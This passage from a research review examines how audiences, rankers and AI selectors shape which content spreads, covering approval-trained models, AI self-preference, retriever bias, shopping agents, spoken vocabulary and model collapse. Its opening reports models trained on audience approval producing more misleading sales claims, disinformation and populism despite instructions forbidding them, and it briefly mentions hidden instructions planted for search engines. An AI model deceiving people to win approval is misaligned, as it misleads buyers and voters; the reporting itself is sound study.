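Nine of the ten rates rose, but some of the large percentage increases represent few messages. Qwen's 40% increase in misleading sales claims, for example, is about 4 more pitches in 1,024. Some of the headline comparisons also mix different runs. The abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populism.

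"Disinformation" is also a narrower measure than it sounds. A message counted as disinformation only if it contained numbers that were missing from the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80, which is an error. But a correct number from the model's general knowledge would also have counted.

On social media, training narrowed the gap between the two models' disinformation rates from 6.1 percentage points to 0.7. This may be because the simulated readers liked a moderate number of specific figures, so Qwen learned to add figures and Llama learned to cut back on them. With only two models, the narrowing could easily be a coincidence. If the explanation is right, the same audience can make one model less accurate and another more accurate, depending on where each starts.

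The results also depended on who was choosing. When El and Zou replaced the characters with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased. But averaged over both models and both training methods, election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

El and Zou showed 38 real people pairs of sales pitches by Llama, one written before training with text feedback and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The significance test treated all 925 answers as independent, though each person gave about 24 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty. El and Zou also did not measure whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

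El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the harm could come from the extra training itself rather than from the audience's choices. Adding a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can increase misleading content even when the instructions forbid it. It is weaker evidence about how often this would happen outside the experiment, where customers can return a product and voters can check a claim.

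### Whether quality can pay for itself

Readers can punish poor content only if they can recognise it, and looking for better content takes effort. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) uses replicator equations to examine when readers will make that effort.

In the model, m producers each make one item per period. High-quality items cost c_H to make and low-quality ones cost nothing, but both earn the same reward r per view. Each of n readers has time for a fraction σ of the items, and a high-quality item is worth b more to a reader than a low-quality one. Passive readers pick at random, while active readers incur a search cost c_A and read the high-quality items first. Producers and readers both tend to switch to whichever option has the higher payoff at the time.

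If x is the share of high-quality items, an active reader's advantage over a passive one is

mσ(1 − x)b − c_A when x is at least σ

mx(1 − σ)b − c_A when x is below σ

Searching pays little when good items are rare, because there is little to find. It also pays little when nearly everything is good, because a random pick will do. The benefit is greatest when there are just enough good items to fill a reader's time (x = σ). If searching isn't worthwhile even then, it never is. The condition for this is

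mσ(1 − σ)b < c_A

Readers then stop searching, high-quality items earn nothing extra, and producers stop making them. Chujyo and colleagues call this outcome collapse. Raising the reward per view cannot prevent it, because low-quality items would earn the increase too.

When searching can be worthwhile for readers, good and bad content may coexist. If quality falls, more readers search, which makes quality more profitable again. The shares of searching readers and high-quality producers oscillate less and less until they settle. In one example, with 20 producers, 100 readers who each see half the items, b = 3, r = 1 and both costs at 2, about 93% of producers make high-quality items although only about 4% of readers search, so a few choosy readers can support quality for everybody. Under other conditions, the model reaches a boundary regime, in which every reader searches but views bring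 in only enough money for some producers to make good items (60% in one example).

Collapse is still possible even where coexistence is stable. In the same example, searching isn't worth a reader's effort if fewer than about 7% of items are good, so a market that starts with few good items and few active readers may never recover.

Chujyo and colleagues suggest that generative AI could push markets towards collapse by making good items harder to find. The number of items also matters. In their model, each reader sees a fixed fraction of all items, so the number seen grows with the total. Real readers have limited time, so in the next table each reader sees only ten items, while the rewards and costs stay the same.

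| Items available | Share that are high-quality | Number of high-quality items | Readers who search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 19 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 100% |

The hundred readers produce 1,000 views, enough to fund 500 high-quality items at a cost of 2 each. Any further items are low-quality, and they do no harm as long as readers can still find the good ones. But if finding the good ones among 10,000 items costs a reader more than about 30, nobody searches and all 500 disappear. In the model, search tools and trustworthy labels therefore matter more than the volume of poor content. The model assumes that active readers recognise quality perfectly, which the LinkedIn and sales results give some reason to doubt.

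AI summaries can do the searching for readers, but they may also lead producers to serve narrower audiences. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) models producers who divide limited space between information that everyone values, such as whether a product is durable, and information for a particular audience, such as whether it suits a certain lifestyle. Producers include the general information partly to attract people outside their core audience. Once AI summaries are reliable enough, those people use the summaries instead, and producers concentrate on their most devoted readers. Their content becomes more specialised, and in that sense more polarised, even if the summaries are perfectly balanced. The effect is weaker when more producers compete.

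This result is theoretical, but the first step is already happening. Liu and Zhu cite a field experiment in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8%.

### When a model does the choosing

People increasingly let AI models choose for them, and the models tend to choose text that other models wrote. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models had to recommend one item from each pair, and saw every pair in both orders because some tended to pick whatever came first. A small group of people judged the texts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, without knowing who had written them.

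| Item and writer | People chose the model's text | Models chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part and six judged each kind of item. Even so, the gap for products is too large to dismiss easily. For papers and films, people also mostly preferred GPT-4's text, so some of the models' preference there may reflect better writing.

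Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that nobody told the models who had written each text, so the bias need not involve recognising an AI author. This objection matters for whether the bias counts as discrimination, but much less for cultural selection, since a style that models favour will spread whether or not they recognise where it came from.

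Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model favours its own writing. The analysis splits the rate at which model j chooses text by model i into four parts:

choice rate = overall average + appeal of writer i + leaning of chooser j + γ if i and j are the same model

The last term, γ, was only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. A seller could therefore write one description for all of them, and competition between models would do little to protect other styles. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculations use public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

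Newer models show some preference for their own writing when they screen job applications. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications. Judging by the letters alone, they ranked Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini highest, and all nine marked down letters by the two small models that can run on a personal computer. When the CV was included, the differences between writing models shrank and self-preference became more prominent. DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured its own letters the most, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no self-preference. In the worst pairing of writing models, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model they had used.

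The letters all scored close to the maximum for positive sentiment, averaging about 0.996 out of 1 for every writing model. The covariance in the Price equation is close to zero when a trait hardly varies, so screeners could not have selected for positive sentiment even if they favoured it. They responded to features that did vary, such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. The experiment had no human screeners, so it can't show whether the favoured letters were simply better.

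### Getting past the search engine

Before a model can recommend a page, a search system has to find it. Many search systems use dense retrievers, programs that convert queries and passages into embeddings and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Several studies found that these retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning. One explanation was that retrievers give higher scores to predictable wording, which is typical of language models.

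In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested retrievers before and after their usual final training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and relevant passages. They mixed human passages with versions rewritten by the model Llama 2 and scored how well each kind ranked. The table shows results for one retriever, Contriever, on two sets of queries. A higher score means relevant passages came first more often.

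| | Human passages | Model-written passages |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims, before final training | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Scientific claims, after | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| General questions, before final training | 23.5 | 19.6 |
| General questions, after | 25.9 | 32.5 |

The retriever Contriever favoured human-written text before its final training and model-written text afterwards. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before this training but consistently favoured model-written text after it. Measurements of the text's predictability did not explain the change. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that relevant passages in the training data share superficial features with model-written text, and that retrievers learn to use those features as a shortcut. If so, developers could reduce the bias by changing the training data.

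Businesses already try to write for AI search, which is called generative engine optimisation. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, mostly about home internet. They compared pages within the same website, because popular sites receive more citations for many reasons. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages on other sites without one, but 3% fewer than pages on the same site without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Consultants recommend such blocks, and their advice looks better than it is because well-cited sites use them more.

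An increase of one standard deviation in how well a page's best paragraph matched users' questions was associated with 15.5% more citations. But for ChatGPT, all the measured page features together explained 2.8% of the variation within websites, whereas the results of ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. ChatGPT rewrites the user's question each time into new queries that publishers can't see.

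Machine selectors also favour well-known brands. ChatGPT added brands from its training data to its search queries, and 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. When Chen and Koudas changed the brand names on products with identical facts, the rankings changed. A brand that appeared often in a model's training data can therefore keep its advantage in new answers, which is a form of positive frequency dependence.

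The boundary between helpful editing and manipulation is hard to enforce. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, points out that useful rewrites and hidden instructions to a model both work by changing the text that the search engine reads.

Shopping agents, which pick products on a customer's behalf, respond to layout too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels, and estimated a score U for each product so that

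chance of choosing product j = e^(U_j) / (sum of e^U over all eight products)

e^U works like relative fitness, because doubling it doubles a product's sales relative to every rival. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied e^U by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents also favoured products with high ratings, low prices or an "Overall Pick" label, and penalised sponsored ones. Telling them to ignore position made little difference.

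Allouah and colleagues then had another model use competitors' sales data to rewrite product descriptions, leaving the products unchanged. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

### Which traits win, and for how long

| Selector | Traits it favours | Main evidence |
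|---|---|---|
| News readers | Negative words | Randomised headline trials on one site |
| Twitter's ranking in 2023 | Anger, partisanship, hostility | Audit of 806 users' feeds |
| LinkedIn readers and ranking | Length, few links, positive tone | Comparisons of posts by the same author, without randomisation |
| Simulated buyers and voters | Misleading claims, populist language | Training experiments with two small models |
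| Models choosing products | Model-written descriptions | Paired comparisons with older models and few human judges |
| AI job screeners | Letters by certain models | Large experiment without human screeners |
| Dense retrievers | Model-written passages, after common training | Tests before and after training |
| AI search engines | Close match to the query, known brands | Comparisons within websites and brand-name experiments |
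| Shopping agents | Top-row position, endorsements, good ratings | Randomised mock shop |

No trait does well everywhere. Anger did well on Twitter and positivity on LinkedIn, while the cover letters were too uniformly cheerful for tone to matter. Several kinds of machine selector favour model-written text, but most of the evidence comes from older models.

A platform can change a trait's fitness without anyone producing different content, as Deezer did by excluding AI tracks from its recommendations. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that most large platforms have not followed. It cites YouTube's statement that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's audience, and Spotify's statement that such disclosure is no reason to rank a track lower. Where rewards depend only on attention, a machine-made item that attracts as much attention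 as a human-made one earns as much and costs less to make.

Fitness also changes when customers hand their choices to machines. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, people chose GPT-4's description 36% of the time and models chose it 89% of the time. If a fraction q of customers let a model choose, the description wins with a probability of

0.36 + 0.53q

Machine-written descriptions would win more than half of all choices once q, the share of customers who let a machine choose for them, passes about 0.26. Sellers would then have a reason to switch to machine-written descriptions, even though nearly three quarters of customers would still choose for themselves and mostly prefer the human version. The calculation counts every human judgment that didn't favour the machine-written text as a vote for the human-written one, although the judges could also say they had no preference.

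These advantages may not last long. In the home internet study, ChatGPT's citations changed so much that two periods ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the variation between pages on the same site. In the mock shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row after an update, and market shares shifted substantially even though the sellers had changed nothing.

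## How people copy, avoid and rely on machine output

People who keep reading phrases that a chatbot uses often may start to use them, and may stop when they learn that the phrases sound like a chatbot. Copying spreads a machine's patterns beyond the text it generates, and avoidance limits that spread. Many people also hand whole tasks to AI, which affects what others can later learn from those people.

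### ChatGPT's words in conversation

A word in an article may come from the writer or from the writer's chatbot, so articles are poor evidence that people themselves have changed. Unscripted speech is better evidence. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended to April 2026) started with about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 onwards and kept the 824,634 in which at least two people took turns and a classifier judged the speech spontaneous.

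To find out which words ChatGPT favours, researchers had OpenAI's models polish human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. "Delve" came at or near the top for the early models. For each word, they then built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the weights so that the mix's frequency matched the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap between the two after that is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

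| Podcasts | "Delve" against its control, 13 to 18 months after release | In the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The 95% interval for science and technology runs from 22% to 63%. The effect was weaker in fields further from science and technology, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly so. The typical word peaked at about 50% above its control. When Yakura and colleagues tried 28 false release dates from before ChatGPT, the same words showed no change at those dates.

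So something began to make these words more common around the time of ChatGPT's release. The podcasts can't show whether speakers picked them up from ChatGPT or from emails, articles and other speakers, but the route doesn't affect a word's fitness.

Talking directly with a chatbot can change which words people use, as an experiment with 496 people shows. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, but a chatbot can have the same conversation with millions of people. The experiment was a single session,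 so it didn't measure how long the habit lasts.

AI-associated words are rare in speech. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or about one extra use in 80 hours of talk at a normal speaking pace. The increase was not statistically significant. Use of the 20 AI-associated words studied rose by about 23% overall, compared with 3% for a set of synonyms, though six of the 20 fell, including "crucial" and "realm". Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so part of the change could reflect a different mix of speakers.

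### The reputation of "delve"

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that had become suspiciously common in scientific papers and peer reviews. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a server where scientists post their work. "Delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in April 2024. "Significant", which Geng and Trotta had pointed out in an earlier, little-cited paper, continued to rise.

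Authors may have dropped the notorious words, or the models may have stopped producing them. GPT-4o, a new ChatGPT model, came out in May 2024. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 uses "delve" much less often than the early models did. Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have caused a later drop. But April and May are close together, and the decline lasted months, so both causes could have contributed.

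In the podcasts, use of "delve" fell below the control, which suggests that speakers avoided the word. If they had merely stopped hearing it from ChatGPT, their use should have drifted back towards the control. The largest fall came in the sample of all categories, where the word had hardly risen, so many people who had never picked it up may have heard of its reputation. The estimate for that sample is imprecise (the interval runs from −57% to −7%), and a control that matched a word's history before 2022 is less reliable by 2026. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed up.

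People can avoid words associated with AI and still use it. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, found that words whose use rises and then falls have become more common in arXiv abstracts than they were earlier in the past decade. They also proved that penalising signs of AI can lead some people to use AI more.

An editor who rejects stock phrases can lead a writer to switch to AI. In a hypothetical example, stock phrases lower the quality of the writer's own draft by 4 points. An AI draft would be 3 points better in substance, but its stock phrases would lower its quality by 8. The writer therefore uses their own draft, which scores −4 against −5 for the AI draft. Then an editor starts rejecting anything that contains such phrases. Removing them takes effort equivalent to 6 points for the writer's draft and 8.5 for the AI draft, so the totals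 become −6 and −5.5, and the writer switches to AI. This can happen only if the writer's own prose already contains phrases the editor would reject, as some human prose does.

### Labels and guesses

People rate creative writing lower when they learn that AI made it. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, had people rate the same writing with and without that information. Across 16 experiments with 27,000 participants, disclosure lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Changing a story's perspective, humanising the AI or describing the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

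The penalty also varies with what people expect of a medium. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes an experiment in which listeners liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them, but the same information had no consistent effect for electronic music. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that people distrust AI text where they believe some items are machine-made and others aren't, as on Amazon.

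People may rate content lower without sharing it less. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which labels saying only that a post was made with AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it, while labels warning that a post might mislead did more to discourage sharing. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites other studies in which people engaged less with labelled content, which would give creators a reason to hide their use of AI.

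Most content carries no label, and people seldom supply one in their heads. If a reader thinks there is a probability p that AI wrote a message, the reader's impression of the sender should be

impression = (1 − p) · impression if human + p · impression if AI

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested how 647 Americans judged the sender of a message. Participants who knew that AI had written the message thought much less of the sender. Those who weren't told who or what had written it judged the sender as favourably as those who knew that a person had, as if there were no chance that AI had written it. Yet 46% of the participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who often use AI are no more suspicious of unlabelled messages than anyone else.

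People's taste affects their guesses about whether a picture was made by a person or by AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people made this judgement about each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. Respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite, whether or not a human had made it. Those who most disliked AI art chose AI-made favourites less often than its keenest supporters did (47% against 60%). But in every group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite and believed a human had made it. The respondents came to the test through a blog, so they may not be typical, though there is little reason to think that most people would do better.

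### Why rarity matters only if people can tell

If people tire of machine-made work as it becomes common, human work should gain an advantage by being scarce. This is negative frequency dependence, and it can stop either kind of work from taking over.

First names show the effect clearly. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) used American birth records since 1935 to estimate how a name's growth depends on its popularity. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6%. France, Norway and the Netherlands had similar patterns. Parents can hear which names are common, so they don't need a detector to avoid them.

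Frequency alone cannot explain booms and busts, because a fad passes through the same level of popularity as it rises and as it falls. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced such cycles in dog breeds by assuming that collectors prefer whatever is new. The word "delve" also had different fitness at the same frequency, apparently because of what listeners had learned about it.

Machine-made work as a whole is harder to avoid than one word. Suppose machine-made items would leave 20% more copies than human ones if nobody cared about their origin. As their share m grows, people become warier and skip anything they believe to be machine-made with probability m. They recognise a fraction d of machine-made items and wrongly suspect a fraction f of human ones. The two kinds then do equally well when

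1.2 · (1 − dm) = 1 − fm

| Machine-made items recognised (d) | Human items wrongly suspected (f) | Long-run machine-made share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 17% |
| 80% | 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

The third row roughly matches people's accuracy in the picture test, if they were equally likely to mislabel human and machine-made pictures. The dislike of machine-made work is the same in all four rows. When people are purely guessing, that dislike affects human and machine-made work equally, so it doesn't protect human work.

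Many music listeners may have AI-generated tracks in their playlists without realising it. In a survey of eight countries that Deezer published in November 2026, 74% of 6,672 streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer compared this with the roughly 57% of new subscribers from other services who had at least one such track. These are different groups, and nobody asked the new subscribers what they believed. If the groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI tracks without realising it, since no more than 26% could have suspected any. But people who switch services may have larger or more unusual collections than people who stay.

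The survey also suggests that better information would change some listeners' behaviour. Among streaming users, 41% said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, while 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

### Learning from the best performer

AI can also change culture by changing how well people learn from each other. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends a model of cumulative culture that Joseph Henrich published in 2004. In Henrich's model, learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a lucky or inventive few do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. Culture therefore advances through these few, even if the average learner always falls short.

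Each result comes from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values, which describes the best of several attempts. Its peak lies a distance A below the skill of the person copied, and B sets the spread. For N learners, measured from that person's skill,

average result = −A + 0.577B

expected best result = −A + B · (0.577 + ln N)

A is strictly the most likely loss, though Zhong and colleagues call it the average loss. The average is slightly smaller because of the long upper tail.

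The paper assumes that AI reduces both A and B. People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while people who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the result. In the main comparison, complementary use cuts A by 20% and B by 5%, and substitute use cuts both by half. The table applies these cuts to 1,000 learners with hypothetical starting values of A = 4 and B = 1.

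| | A | B | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | 3.42 below | 3.48 above |
| Assistance | 3.2 | 0.95 | 2.65 below | 3.91 above |
| Substitution | 2 | 0.5 | 1.71 below | 1.74 above |

Substitution gives the average learner the best result, but the population progresses most slowly under it. With substitution, average skill after ten generations would be 14.0 points above the original model, compared with 27.9 without AI and 32.5 with assistance.

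Individuals still have a reason to choose substitution. In the model, learner i meets a random learner k and copies k's way of using AI with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ(z_k − z_i)))

where z is skill and δ, which Zhong and colleagues set at 10, controls how strongly people respond to a difference. A lead of 0.1 points persuades 73% of people, and a lead of 0.3 persuades 95%. Everyone copies the same top performer, so people who substitute benefit from discoveries that others make. If half of the 1,000 learners in the example used no AI and half substituted, the best result would still be about 2.9 points above the model, while the substituters would do 1.7 points better than the others on average. The others would have good reason to switch, and progress would slow as they did. In a population where anyone can meet anyone, substitution was the only strategy that survived.

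The damage took time to appear in the simulations. When 10% of people used AI at the start, the population that adopted substitution led for 18 generations before the one that adopted assistance overtook it.

Whether AI slows progress depends on the balance between the two cuts. If AI reduces A by a fraction a and B by a fraction b, it slows progress when

b / a > A / (B · (0.577 + ln N))

The right-hand side is 0.53 in the example, so assistance that cuts the typical loss by 20% must cut the spread by less than 11% to speed up progress. Zhong and colleagues' starting values, A = 1 and B = 0.5, lower that limit to 5.3%, barely above the 5% they assumed. With those values, assistance speeds up progress by only about half a percent. The model's finding that substitution does harm is much more robust than its finding that assistance helps.

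Population size matters too. With only ten learners, the best one in the example would finish 1.12 points below the model without AI, so the skill would decay. Assistance would reduce the decay to 0.46 points a generation and substitution to 0.56. A small community trying to keep an old craft alive might therefore gain even from substitution. Large populations have more to lose, because they produce more exceptional learners. (A remark in the paper's supplement has this the wrong way round, but its formula and simulations agree.)

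### Competition between groups

In cultural group selection, a practice spreads because groups that have it do better than groups that don't. The usual example is altruism. Helping others puts the helper at a disadvantage, but a group of helpers may outperform a selfish group, whose members then copy the helpers or lose out to them. Assistance is similar in Zhong and colleagues' model, since it reduces each person's immediate skill but maintains the supply of exceptional learners.

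They divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one without AI, one where 10% used assistance and one where 10% used substitution. People learned skills only within their group but could copy ways of using AI from outsiders. In one pair of simulations, assistance took over all three groups when people had an 85% chance of looking inside their own group for someone to copy, and substitution took over when there was no boundary between groups. The printed settings probably contain a misprint, because they show the same cut in A for both uses of AI, which would leave substitution with no individual advantage.

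In a larger set of runs, assistance spread only when the chance of looking inside the group was above about 90%. With three equal groups, this means no more than about 7% of encounters crossed a boundary. The boundary must be this strong because a single substituter who joins an assisting group will do better than their neighbours, who may then copy them. If the group can keep substitution out until its members are more skilled than outsiders, outsiders who meet them will start copying assistance.

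Strong boundaries help only if each group remains large enough to produce its own exceptional learners. In the numerical example, if 1,000 learners split into ten isolated groups of 100, assistance advances each group by 1.72 points a generation, slightly less than the 1.74 that all 1,000 would gain together with substitution.

### Whether AI narrows the spread of skill

Experiments on homogenization are only indirect evidence for the model's main assumption. They mostly measure how similar people's ideas are, whereas B measures how much people's performance varies. Two stories can have nothing in common and be equally good, so a difference in ideas doesn't imply a difference in performance.

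AI often does narrow that spread. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews research in which inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones, and novices in customer support gained most from an assistant trained on successful agents' conversations. But this is different from the narrowing in the model, because helping beginners catch up doesn't make the best people any worse, whereas a cut in B also lowers the top results. To test the assumption, researchers would have to measure whether AI makes exceptional results rarer.

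AI tends to widen the spread in performance when users must judge for themselves which advice to accept. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI business advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, because strong businesses gained and weak ones lost. Anand (2026) found in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* that access to a language model raised average performance when people taught themselves a technical subject, but the gains were very uneven. They depended on how well people could question the model and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge.

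The other assumption, that AI reduces the typical loss in learning, depends on whether people keep the tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface did 48% better in maths practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints produced no such loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares three further trials. In two, people who had used AI did worse afterwards without it, while in the third they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. In all three, people who asked for explanations or hints, or otherwise stayed engaged, did better than those who asked for finished work. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who did better may simply have been more motivated.

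If later generations always have AI, losing the ability to do routine work without it may matter little. The loss matters more for people trying to surpass the AI or catch its errors. For them, substituting AI for their own skill could increase A, and the model would then underestimate the harm.

The model could also overstate the harm, because AI in the model only changes how well people copy each other and never discovers anything itself. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI does make a discovery. Their 1,155 participants earned points by moving through networks in which the best route began with losses. People dislike losses, and only one of the 600 participants in the human-only populations discovered the strategy of taking losses first. A simple learning program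 found it within minutes.

In 15 other populations, three such programs joined the first generation of eight players. Later players could see past scores and choose whom to learn from, and 90% of the first learners chose a machine. The machines left after the first generation, but in nine of these populations people still used the strategy in all four later generations. In the other six, people learned the strategy but then lost it. The researchers designed the task so that the strategy was hard for people to find, easy for them to learn and obviously better. Some moves in Go also fit this description, but essays and songs fit it less often because people disagree about what counts as better.

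Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that speed could also compensate. Substitution halves progress per generation in the example, so people who substitute would keep up if AI let them complete two rounds of learning in the time others take for one.

### How separate groups really are

The boundaries between groups in the model limit whose way of using AI people copy, but not what the AI gives them. If isolated companies or countries all use the same few AI models, they may still come to resemble each other, and selection between groups requires the groups to differ. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, AI suggestions drew Indian writers towards American habits without any contact between the two groups. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

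To study ChatGPT's position in a network, Yakura and colleagues simulated a population in which people copy their neighbours and one source never changes its preferred word. When that source had many connections, its word spread much further than when it was an ordinary speaker, and reached people who had no direct contact with it. Zhong and colleagues recommend more specialised models and more varied training data, which would help groups stay different even when they all use AI.

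Tests without AI may offer protection, as strong group boundaries do. Substitution prevails in the model because people gain from whatever skill they show with AI's help, and a test without AI directly changes that incentive for each person. Yao studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for programming practice, and linked some of them to two elite contests that ban AI. AI use can't be seen in practice records, so Yao looked for a likely sign of it: more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections.

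Among users with no link to the contests, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain in rating, but there was no significant difference among users with a link. For recent entrants who reached the university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). Yao interprets these results to mean that the qualifying rounds admit people who learn with AI and exclude those who let it practise for them. But the study didn't assign people to these groups, and the pattern didn't begin cleanly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so it may partly reflect stronger programmers solving problems in fewer attempts.

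## How published content returns as training data

Models learn from published text and pictures, and earlier models made a growing share of both. A model's habits can therefore pass to later models through the web, even if no developer intends it. Researchers call any model-generated material in a training set "synthetic data", whether the developer made it on purpose or collected it by accident.

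### From a web page to the next model

According to *The Collapse of GPT* in Communications of the ACM, developers gather text from sources such as book databases, Wikipedia and Common Crawl's archive of the web. They filter it, train a model on what remains, and release the model. People then use the model to write new pages, and a later crawl collects some of them.

The route is easier to follow for pictures. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures per request, and users can enlarge the ones they like. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the JourneyDB dataset contains only pictures that users enlarged. Another dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, includes generated pictures chosen by a program trained on people's ratings. Those raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised,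 rich and democratic societies. Some people's taste has therefore shaped this material before any developer filters it.

To exclude machine-made pages, a developer first has to recognise them. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier experiments on training with synthetic data give no way to judge an unlabelled collection. Detectors help, but filtering with them also deletes human writing. If a third of English pages involve AI, deleting every page flagged by Visokay and colleagues' main detector would reduce that share to about an eighth. On bilingual pages, where the detector makes far more mistakes, the same rule would delete more than a quarter of the human writing. A filter meant to protect human culture could therefore remove a lot of it from communities that have little text online.

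### How rare items disappear

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and eventually of quality, when models train repeatedly on model output. Chance alone can start it. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 texts, and one of them contains a dialect word. A model produces 1,000 new texts, each a perfect copy of a text it picks at random from the archive. The developer deletes the old archive and trains the next model on the copies. The chance that the dialect word disappears in this round is

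(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

Once it has gone, no later model can bring it back.

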